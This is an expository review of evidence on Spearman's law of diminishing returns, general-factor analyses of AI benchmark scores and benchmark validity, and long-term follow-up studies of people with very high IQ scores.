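The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who discovered g in 1904, suggested in 1927 that it matters less at higher levels of ability. He had little evidence beyond some data on "normal" and "defective" children and a comparison with steam engines, in which doubling the coal does not double the speed. The idea later became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

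Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the differentiation hypothesis in 1989 with data from the norm samples of the Wechsler tests. They sorted people into five bands by their score on one subtest and calculated the average correlation among subtests within each band, correcting for differences in spread. *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996) reports their results and those Richard Lynn obtained in 1992 from a Scottish sample with similar bands.

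| IQ band | Adults (WAIS-R) | Children (WISC-R) | Scottish children (WISC-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78 to 92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93 to 107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108 to 122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The correlations are much higher among low scorers than among high scorers, but most of the fall happens below the average, and in all three samples the correlation rises slightly between the two highest bands. The table is therefore good evidence that people with very low scores tend to do badly at everything, but it is no evidence that correlations keep falling as scores rise above 110. The top band also covers about 7 per cent of the population, and only about one in fifty of those people would have an IQ above 145.

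Deary and colleagues disliked the correction for spread, which, like any correction for range restriction, assumes the answer. They used results from 10,535 Irish pupils on eight aptitude tests to select two groups that needed no correction. One group centred on an IQ of about 90 and the other on about 110, with the same spread of ability and age. When they chose the groups by verbal, numerical or spatial ability, g was more pervasive in the lower group. Hardly anyone in the upper group can have scored above 130 on the selection test, so this result too is about the middle of the ability range.

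The evidence from younger children is weaker. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) used four tests that British twins had taken at ages 7, 9 and 10. More than 9,000 children were included at age 7. At each age, they split the children into two groups by their score on the test most closely related to g, then ran a principal component analysis on the other three tests. They repeated this for two samples, each containing one twin from every pair.

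In all six comparisons, the first component was stronger in the lower half, but the difference was significant only at age 7. In one sample at that age, the first component accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance in the lower half and 42.3 per cent in the upper half. With three tests, the figure would be 33.3 per cent even if the tests were uncorrelated, so these percentages correspond to average correlations of only about 0.19 and 0.13. The six comparisons are also far from independent, because twins resemble each other and many of the children took part at several ages. Arden and Plomin dropped scores more than three standard deviations from the average to keep outliers from distorting the results. This is sensible for a study of the whole population, but it removes the children at the very top.

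*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. On average, both the correlations among tests and their loadings on g fell as ability rose, and the size of this effect hardly changed over the century. This is the best evidence for the law. However, Korneev and colleagues note that only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed it, and they cite a criticism that the meta-analysis left out recent work with newer methods. Some large studies found no convincing effect, including one with two samples of more than 25,000 Danish conscripts. Averaging many studies reduces random error, but it would not correct a flaw in the tests that biased most of the results in the same direction.

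### How tests can imitate the law

Dividing a sample by total score can lower the correlations between subtests. Among people with the same total score, anyone who does better on one subtest must do worse on the others combined. Eleven subtests with equal spread would therefore correlate at −0.1 on average within such a group, however strongly they correlate in the population. Detterman and Daniel avoided this by sorting people on a single subtest. Deary and colleagues, and Arden and Plomin, did the same and also left that subtest out of the analysis.

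Splitting alone can't explain why the top and bottom bands in the table differ. An IQ of 78 is as far from the average as an IQ of 122, so restricting the range of ability should lower the correlations equally in both bands. Something else must differ between high and low scores, possibly the tests themselves.

Ceilings are the simplest case. The observed correlation between two tests is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

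Suppose that two abilities correlate at 0.60 among both low scorers and high scorers. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90 in the lower group, the observed correlation there is 0.54. If many people in the upper group get nearly everything right, the reliability of each test might be only 0.50, which would reduce the observed correlation to 0.30. A researcher would see a fall about as large as the one Detterman and Daniel reported for adults, even though the abilities are equally related in both groups.

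Much milder distortions also have an effect. Korneev and colleagues simulated test scores for which the law was false, then stretched the scores below average and squeezed those above it, as happens when a test has more easy questions than hard ones. Scores two standard deviations below and above average moved to 2.11 below and 1.91 above. In a second simulated dataset, also without the law, they removed the people with the highest general ability, and in a third they built in a real decline in the loadings. They chose the settings so that all three datasets had correlations much like those of the recruits.

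Korneev and colleagues analysed each dataset with moderated factor analysis, a newer method that avoids splitting the sample and lets the loadings change steadily with g. When only the loadings could change, they fell as ability rose in all three datasets. The fall was roughly three times as steep in the dataset without the ablest people as in the one where the law was true. The other changes the method detected differed somewhat between the datasets, but the team concluded that it could not clearly separate the real effect from the imitations.

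One remedy is to convert the scores to a normal curve before the analysis, as Arden and Plomin did. This removes the skew, but it assumes that the underlying abilities are normally distributed. The order of the scores cannot show whether that assumption is right, just as it cannot show the size of the gaps between IQs. If the true distribution is skewed, the conversion could hide a real effect or create a false one.

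Low motivation, illness or trouble with the language can also make g appear stronger among low scorers. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers with varying amounts of these problems, which lower a person's scores on many subtests at once. People who have them end up among the low scorers, and because some are much worse affected than others, the subtests correlate more strongly in that group.

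Nonlinear factor analysis, described in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, is another way to avoid dividing the sample. It adds a term for the square of g:

score = a × g + c × g² + remainder

If c is negative, each further unit of g adds less to the score. With a = 0.7 and c = −0.05, for example, an extra unit adds about 0.7 for an average person and about 0.4 for someone three standard deviations above average. A test ceiling would also make c negative, because scores flatten out near the maximum. The estimate of c comes mostly from people near the average, so the 0.4 would largely be an extrapolation.

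Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, found a problem with two other modern criteria for the law: a skewed distribution of estimated general ability, and people's results becoming more uneven as that ability rises. Both criteria are sensitive to whether people with higher averages have more or less varied scores, but in opposite directions, so data that satisfy one will often fail the other.

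Overall, there is probably a modest decline across the whole range of ability, most of it below the average. There is hardly any evidence either way for people with IQs above 145.

### One factor among AI models

Researchers run factor analyses on AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the subtests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers 591 language models, which were left after models that were too similar were removed from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard. The correlations among 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas human test batteries typically average 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

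Part of this difference comes from the tests. Many of the benchmarks had hundreds or thousands of items, and their median reliability was 0.97, so measurement error lowered the correlations only slightly. Among the six tests with about 50 items or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery, with no spatial tasks. Ilić and Gignac note that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so they don't think the narrow content explains the whole difference.

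The smaller factors did not match human ones. Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of tests (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge), but the four-group statistical model did not fit. HellaSwag, in which an AI model picks the most plausible continuation of a short story, was meant to measure reasoning. It correlated at 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test also in the reasoning group, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a test in the reading group that involves resolving ambiguous sentences. Labels from research on people may be wrong for AI models. Ilić and Gignac called their main factor "artificial general ability" because they thought it might reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

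A more likely reason for the high correlations is that the models differed so much in size. If children aged 6 to 16 were tested together, vocabulary and height would correlate strongly, because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, larger language models are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026) examined this effect across 19 reasoning and language tasks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve predicting a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, and correlated the differences across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

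Model size therefore explains some of the overlap, though a good deal remains after adjusting for it. The adjusted figure is close to the human one, but the tests are too different for that to mean much. Adjusting for size is also debatable, because if larger models reason better, the adjustment removes some of the ability that the tests are supposed to measure.

In Kearns's ordinary factor analysis of the unadjusted scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for size and proposes a different model, in which size influences the factors directly. That model has two factors of similar strength, with 41 and 36 per cent. But the split was almost the same, 41 and 37 per cent, in a version that ignored size and only converted the percentages to a log-odds scale, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index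 does. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the conversion. The number of abilities a factor analysis finds can thus depend on the same arbitrary choice of scale that determines how large score gaps are.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for changes over time, the closest thing in AI to Spearman's law. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first principal component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the following six months, and 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. The last figure is very weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it comes from only four models. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which would reduce the component's share of the variance even if the abilities had not separated.

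Scores from more recent models on harder benchmarks still show a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* reports a single factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks consist of tasks that resemble paid work, and buyers want to know whether they measure anything that ordinary benchmarks don't. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied this using a leaderboard captured on 6 July 2026. Minimum coverage rules left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times.

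Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic. GDPval contains professional tasks and scores models by comparing their outputs in pairs, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 contains command-line tasks. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools over several steps, the latter in banking. The other eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve.

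Zhu fixed the predictions and thresholds before the analysis, using Kearns's results as a guide.

| Prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%; met |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than for other factors | 50.5%; met |
| Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points; narrowly missed |
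| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | The analysis retains a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, and more than on any other | No such factor; failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benefit | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055); met |

Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The dominant factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this fall was −5.3 to 32.7 points, so missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means very little. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points. Like size, date is awkward to adjust for, because later models have better training methods and the adjustment removes real progress along with anything spurious.

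Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. In this method, the researcher generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real data, and keeps a factor only if it covers more variance than 95 per cent of its random counterparts. The first factor covered 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variance out of a possible 12, far above the threshold of 1.79, while the second covered 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. When Zhu adjusted for date, the analysis again left a single factor, so the economic benchmarks could not have a separate one.

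This rule makes it very hard for a second factor to qualify when the first is so strong. Zhu describes the sample as small for this purpose, but adding models would have made little difference to the result for the unadjusted scores, because the threshold for the second factor falls toward 1 but not below it as the sample grows. A factor with a strength of 0.91 would therefore fail in a sample of any size. Other researchers, using different rules, have found more factors, such as three among 29 models and eight among 60.

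In an exploratory analysis, Zhu also extracted three factors despite the rule. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. But an academic set of hard programming tasks also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad factual knowledge loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" would be a poor name for the factor.

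For the predictive test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. One prediction used the average of the eleven scores, and the other used three factors calculated from them. Zhu tested both on configurations not used for fitting. The average explained 77.1 per cent of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8 per cent. The three factors did better than the average on all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for the gain on τ²-Bench included zero.

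The improvement is small and depends on the prediction method. It appeared with the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. It was also slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks (0.048 on average) than for the four economic ones (0.037). A single average therefore misses some structure, but that structure runs through the whole set of benchmarks and is not specific to paid work. The prediction for each economic benchmark could also draw on the other three, and the prediction for Terminal-Bench v2.1 could draw on the hard programming tasks as well. Zhu did not run the stricter test of removing all four at once.

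The two tests gave different results because they have different criteria. The economic benchmarks could count as a factor only if they shared a lot of variance that the others lacked, whereas the extra factors could improve a prediction with only a little information missing from the average. Zhu recommends that the makers of a new benchmark run both tests and say which one it passed.

The date-related part of the factor is of little use in choosing between two models released in the same month, because it is nearly the same for both. The smaller differences between benchmarks matter more for that choice. A single index can therefore account for most of the variation across the leaderboard and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at banking.

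### Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

Psychologists have long checked what a test measures by looking at how it correlates with other tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that tests of the same thing should correlate strongly and that tests of different things should correlate less. They called these convergent and discriminant validity. In Kearns's example for AI, if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with history trivia as with another mathematics benchmark, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

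Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They left out eight because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format caused problems. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the discriminant test, because the model rankings from a reasoning benchmark often matched those from a knowledge benchmark as closely as those from another reasoning benchmark.

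The answers to individual questions gave the same result. Desai and colleagues predicted these answers with an IRT model, once with a single ability for each pair of benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that the prediction ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities raised that chance by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. So two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark.

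Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with the same label often correlated weakly. Some pairs that supposedly measured bias, or a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero. This could mean that the benchmarks are bad, or that "bias" covers several unrelated things. The distinction between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was well supported. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions for these benchmarks by 0.062.

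The BBQ benchmark is labelled a test of bias, but its accuracy score also depends on how well a model reasons. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or may just be bad at noticing when information is missing. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks; the correlation was 0.15 higher on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore improve the score by making the model reason better, without making it less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new commercial model.

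The scoring method also affected how benchmarks grouped together. Benchmarks on which another AI model grades free-form answers ranked the test-takers similarly, whatever the subject. Desai and colleagues found that format influenced the correlations about twice as strongly as subject did. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, and it can create a factor that reflects the grader more than the models' abilities.

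It is less surprising that the analysis did not separate reasoning from knowledge given how strong the general factor is. Desai and colleagues did not remove this factor, but they suggest doing so in future work. The models they could download ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and this spread probably made scores on all the capability benchmarks correlate. Reasoning and knowledge might still be separable among the best few models, where size varies less, but a study of 53 models includes too few of those to test this.

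### What a common factor leaves open

The statistics of factor analysis assume that the test-takers are a sample from some population, but the models on a leaderboard are not such a sample. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and many models share training data, methods or a parent model. Ilić and Gignac removed more than 3,000 models partly for this reason, though they got similar results when they removed fewer. An interval such as Zhu's therefore describes only the models on one leaderboard.

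Developers also choose what to improve, often with particular benchmarks in mind. If a company works on mathematics, programming and science before every release, its scores on all three will rise together, even if work on one doesn't improve the others. Schooling can make people's abilities correlate in a somewhat similar way, but schools don't design their teaching around the subtests of the WISC.

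Factor analysis is also limited because factors describe differences between test-takers. If every model improved at reasoning by the same amount, the correlations would not change, provided no test had a ceiling. A factor analysis therefore cannot establish how much of an ability the models have. It also reveals little about the leading model, because that model is only one of many in the data and may have an unusual mix of strengths that factors fitted to many weaker models describe badly.

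A common factor need not be a common cause. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which summarises a pattern of correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. The overlap and mutualism theories explain psychometric g in people without assuming such a capacity. In AI models, the factor could come from a shared way of processing information, from shared training text, or from later models being better at most things. Release date accounts for half of the variance in Zhu's dominant factor, but the date itself does not cause a model to answer correctly.

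## Long follow-up studies of high scorers

Factor analysis can show that people who do well on one test do well on others, but not whether they later achieve anything remarkable. To learn that, researchers have to test people when they are young and follow up decades later. Most of these studies are relevant to the threshold hypothesis, the claim that intelligence stops making a difference above some level.

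### Where the threshold is supposed to be

People who believe in a threshold disagree about where it is. Warne (2025), in *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?*, notes that the journalist Malcolm Gladwell and the psychologist Dean Simonton put it at an IQ of 120, while David Feldman put it at 150. About one person in 11 scores above 120 and one in 2,300 above 150, so evidence against the lower threshold may not count against the higher one.

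The hypothesis is most plausible for people who already work in a demanding field. A physicist has to follow the mathematics, and people who can't will drop out. Among those who can, persistence, originality, a good supervisor and luck might decide who does important work. In a more extreme version, further intelligence does harm, for example by making leaders too clever for their followers.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, puts the threshold much lower. He thinks that IQ tests detect serious disability and are nearly uninformative about everyone else. He supports this in *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle (Argument Closed)* with a point about correlations. If IQ is normally distributed, and performance rises exactly in step with it up to 100 but is flat above that, the correlation across the whole population is still 0.86. Taleb's own version of the example gives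 about 0.9. He is right that a strong overall correlation cannot rule out a plateau, so one has to look separately at people above the supposed threshold.

Everyday experience makes a threshold, above which more intelligence stops helping, seem more likely than it is. If some kind of success correlates 0.50 with intelligence, and the relationship is linear throughout, the most successful 1 per cent of people will have an average IQ of 120. Many of them will have unremarkable scores, so someone who tested them might conclude that 120 is enough. *Why the tails come apart* considers whether such patterns come from hidden costs at the extremes, such as the agility that a very tall basketball player loses, but points out that they appear almost everywhere.

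Selection also distorts what clever people see around them. *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* argues that clever people choose friends partly for intelligence and partly for something else they value, such as emotional sensitivity. If intelligence and diligence are unrelated in the population, and a university department admits the top tenth of applicants on the sum of the two, they will correlate at −0.71 among those admitted. Members of the department could then observe that their cleverest colleagues tend to be the least diligent.

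### The top 1 in 10,000

The best evidence about very high scorers comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), the project that gave the SAT to bright 12-year-olds. Its highest-scoring group has 320 members, 253 of them male. Each scored at least 700 on the mathematics part or 630 on the verbal part between 1980 and 1983, before turning 13. Either score puts a child in about the top 1 in 10,000 for that age.

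*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) surveyed the group at about age 23. By then 12 per cent had a doctorate (a PhD or a degree in medicine or law), and 56 per cent had one or intended to get one. Of those pursuing doctorates, 42 per cent were at universities ranked in the American top ten. In a comparable group from the top 1 per cent, 25 per cent obtained doctorates and 21 per cent attended universities of that rank.

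The paper also estimates the group's average IQ at 186. This cannot be right, because the children were selected at one in 10,000, and only about one person in 26 million would score that high on the scale the paper uses. The paper treats one standard deviation of SAT scores among talent-search participants as 16 IQ points. But these participants were in about the top 3 per cent of their age group, so they differed much less in ability than children in general. Allowing for that would lower the average to somewhere in the 150s.

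A later follow-up reached 380 members of this cohort at an average age of 33.6. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compares the doctorates these members earned with those earned by participants in three earlier studies of people in the top 1 per cent.

| Group | Level of ability | People | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
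| Terman's study, from 1920 | Top 1% | 1,528 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, from 1960 | Top 1% | 1,005 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, from the 1970s | Top 1% | 1,975 | 28% | 24% |
| SMPY, from the early 1980s | Top 0.01% | 380 | 52% | 54% |

In the general population, 1 or 2 per cent of people earn a doctorate. The women's figures also show a limit of using such outcomes as criteria, since an outcome can depend on ability only as far as people are free to pursue it. Women in the top 1 per cent were about five times as likely to earn a doctorate in the third study as in the second, and nobody would attribute that difference to a change in intelligence.

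Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, used Google and publication databases to find out what the original 320 had done by about age 38. They give a lower figure for doctorates, 142 people or 44 per cent. Both counts can be right only if nearly all of the 60 people who appear only in the larger sample had doctorates, so the studies may have counted degrees differently. Either figure is about twice the 23 per cent that Kell and colleagues give for the top 1 per cent.

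If ability stopped mattering above 120, or even above 135, the top 1 per cent and the top 1 in 10,000 would earn doctorates at equal rates. A linear relationship fits much better. If the tendency to complete a doctorate correlates 0.50 with ability at every level, and 2 per cent of the population complete one, the expected rates are about 21 per cent in the top 1 per cent and 47 per cent in the top 1 in 10,000. The close match with the observed rates is partly luck, since 0.50 is a round number chosen for convenience and the two groups grew up at different times. But the high rate of doctorates among the 320 can be explained without any special effect of genius.

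Other achievements were far more common in this group than in the general population. Forty-nine of the 320 (15 per cent) held patents, compared with about 1 per cent of American adults. Thirty-six had tenure at a university or college, 24 of them at research-intensive institutions. Fourteen had founded companies, two were vice presidents of Fortune 500 firms and one had advised the president of the United States on national policy. Members of the group had won awards or grants from the National Science Foundation, NASA and Intel, among others.

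Kell and colleagues also count 2,749 awards and accomplishments, or 8.6 per person, but a few people account for much of the total. One person produced 500 of the 872 musical works, and seven people received more than 77 per cent of the grant money. The share of people who achieved something is therefore a better guide to the group's achievement than the total.

The 2006 paper has a more demanding comparison group, 586 students who in 1992 were in the first years of top American doctoral programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. About ten years later, they and the children picked out by the SAT held tenure-track posts at top-50 universities at rates that did not differ significantly. One exam before the age of 13 had therefore identified future professors at leading universities about as well as admission to an elite graduate programme did. More of the former doctoral students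 had patents (26.6 against 14.5 per cent). More of the SAT group had a medical degree, an income of $100,000 or a post at a top-50 university (43.2 against 29.6 per cent), but this combined measure of success favours them because people already enrolled in an engineering doctorate rarely go on to earn a medical degree.

### Quarters of the top 1 per cent

Comparing the 320 with the population mixes the effect of being very able with the effect of having joined SMPY. Comparisons within SMPY partly avoid this. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) divided the 1,975 people from the 1970s into quarters by SAT mathematics score, with about 490 people in each. Lubinski and colleagues report that the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at top-50 universities than the bottom quarter.

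On an IQ-like scale, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 per cent are only about 11 points apart on average. The bottom quarter runs from about 135 to 136.5, and the top quarter starts at 142 and averages about 147. In another study, which Warne cites on the site of the test company RIOT IQ, the top quarter earned doctorates at 1.52 times the rate of the bottom quarter. The straight-line model above predicts a ratio of about 1.8. Some shortfall is expected, because a few of the children in the top quarter will have scored that high by luck on the day.

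High scorers may produce more patents because they get more education. To test this, Park, Lubinski and Benbow in 2008 compared SMPY members who had the same level of degree, and those with higher mathematics scores at 13 still had more patents and scientific publications. The length of schooling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The quality of schooling could still explain some of it, since two people with doctorates in physics may have trained in very different laboratories.

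### Representative cohorts

SMPY has few people of ordinary ability, so it cannot show where a plateau might begin. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for one in four long-running studies of representative samples in the United States and Britain. The 48,558 participants had taken ability tests in youth, and the outcomes included education, income, health, depression and social life. Ability was positively associated with most of them. A straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variance, and allowing the line to curve added an average of only 0.1 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found no evidence of a threshold or that high ability does harm.

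The average of 0.1 should be interpreted cautiously, because it would be small even if certain thresholds were real. Suppose that a straight line explains 10 per cent of the variance in some outcome, and that ability makes no difference above a particular IQ. The table shows how much more of the variance a simple curve (a squared term) would explain.

| IQ above which ability stops mattering | Extra variance explained by a curve |
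|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 120 | 0.16 percentage points |
| 145 | 0.0001 percentage points |

Taleb's version would therefore have been obvious in these data. A plateau at 120 would have been easy to miss from the average alone, because 91 per cent of people score below 120. But about 4,400 people in a sample of this size should score above it, enough to see whether the line flattens there, and Brown and colleagues looked for nonlinearity in several ways. Carl observes in *Nassim Taleb is still wrong about IQ* that none of the lines in their graphs becomes shallower and several become steeper.

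The cohorts include few people with still higher scores. A representative sample of 48,558 should contain about 490 people in the top 1 per cent, 66 with IQs above 145 and five in the top 1 in 10,000. These people would also be split among four studies that used different tests, some of which may have had low ceilings. Brown and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a threshold at 100 and good evidence against one at 120. The case against a threshold at 140 depends mostly on SMPY.

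Taleb learned of the paper in 2024 and declared that he had won the argument because IQ explained almost nothing. He cited a table in which IQ leaves 83 to 100 per cent of the variance unexplained above and below certain scores. Carl, an editor of the magazine *Aporia* and a combative defender of intelligence research, replies that this differs from Taleb's original claim. For one outcome, Taleb's figures imply that IQ explains 7 per cent of the variance among people below 100 and 12 per cent among people above, while it explains about 26 per cent in the whole sample. Range restriction alone would reduce 26 per cent to about 11 per cent in each half. The relation was therefore about as strong as a straight line predicts in the upper half and weaker in the lower half, which is the opposite of what Taleb had argued.

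Carl also objects to how Taleb used a graph of IQ and income. Taleb drew a horizontal line at $40,000 and said that the points above it looked like noise. This selects people by income, but a claim about high IQ requires selecting people by IQ. Removing the lower half of incomes would also reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.33, so the remaining points would look noisier whatever the shape of the relation.

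Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, tested Taleb's claim with people who had taken an online intelligence test. They calculated correlations separately for IQs below 92, from 92 to 108, and above 108. For education the correlations were −0.03, 0.09 and 0.11, and for income −0.04, 0.01 and 0.08. Carl suspects these correlations are tiny because the test had a ceiling or the sample was unusual. Only one of the nine outcomes, people's ratings of themselves as employees, clearly fitted Taleb's claim. It correlated 0.46 with IQ in the lowest group and about 0.05 in the other two. Careless answering might explain this, since someone who clicks at random would do badly on both the test and a questionnaire with reversed questions.

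### Where studies do find a curve

Higher IQ does not always bring better results. Antonakis, House and Simonton reported in 2017 that colleagues' ratings of a few hundred mid-level managers rose with the managers' IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This fits the idea that people find it hard to follow somebody much cleverer than themselves. But the ratings measure how colleagues see the managers, which may differ from how well their teams perform, and a sample like this has few people far above 120, so the decline is less certain than the rise. For creativity, the result depends on the measure. Erceg and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which higher IQ made little further difference to the number of ideas people produced once IQ passed 85, or to the originality of those ideas once it passed 100. The study found no threshold for people's creative achievements.

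The best-known plateau is in earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched Swedish men's military test results with their wages in middle age. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) added that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors and judges were unrelated to cognitive ability. The sample had 59,387 men, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), so the top 1 per cent was about 590 men.

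This result concerns the average ability of men at each wage, whereas the threshold hypothesis concerns the average wage of men at each level of ability. If inheritance or luck puts many moderately able men into the best-paid jobs, average ability can level off among top earners even though each extra IQ point still raises a man's expected pay. Carl notes that Keuschnigg and colleagues themselves reject the claim that higher ability stops mattering beyond a threshold.

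The plateau was also absent in the neighbouring countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same graph with Finnish records, which include 336,000 men with complete data. The results for the two countries were very similar over the lower 90 per cent of earners, but above that the Finnish line became steeper. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th percentile on the test, and men in the top 1 per cent averaged the 80th. The relation was also steepest near the top when ability was on the horizontal axis, which is the arrangement needed to test the threshold hypothesis.

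Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the same shape in Norway and Finland, with more than 350,000 men in each. Terviö considered several explanations for the Swedish result, including differences in how the two countries classify business income and in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but called the difference a mystery. Because the Norwegian and Finnish results agree and come from much larger samples, the plateau looks more like a peculiarity of Sweden or its data than a general fact.

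Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) cited the new results as support for the view that the best performers in nearly every field are extremely smart. But the 80th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 113, and top earners in the two countries scored, on average, only about one standard deviation above median earners. The clearer difference was that almost no top earners had very low scores.

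None of these studies reaches very far up the scale. The Swedish and Finnish armies both report ability in nine bands, and by definition the highest starts at an IQ of about 126. Terviö also used finer scores, but the top 1 per cent on those starts at an IQ of about 135.

### Terman's missing laureates

In the 1920s the American psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of about 140 or more, and followed them for life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who did not qualify for the study, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won the prize for physics. People often cite this as proof that IQ tests overlook genius.

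Lubinski and colleagues blame the choice of test. Terman used the Stanford-Binet, which was highly verbal, and they think both boys would most likely have qualified if he had also tested mathematical reasoning. SMPY's results make that credible. The 185 members whose mathematics scores were far above their verbal scores had an average verbal score of 473. That is very good for a 12-year-old, but a purely verbal search at the level of 1 in 10,000 would have missed these children.

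In *Low Base Rates Prevented Terman from Identifying Future Nobelists*, Warne and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the lack of laureates in Terman's group to their rarity, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose that one child in a million will win a Nobel Prize in science and that every winner comes from the top 1 per cent in intelligence. A child in the top 1 per cent then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Among 1,528 such children, the expected number of winners is 0.15, and the chance that none of them wins is about six in seven. Terman's group would probably have had no laureate even if his test had been perfect.

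Measurement error could also have kept Alvarez and Shockley out, as it can any child near a cut-off. Their story shows that a child who scores below Terman's cut-off can still win a Nobel Prize. But we know about them only because they became famous, and no one writes about the other children who narrowly missed the cut-off and never won anything.

### Volunteers, acceleration and admissions

The children in SMPY had accepted an invitation to a talent search, so they were not a random sample of able children, and their families were probably more ambitious than average. This makes comparing the 320 with the general population risky, but it matters less for comparisons between quarters, because all those children had come through a talent search.

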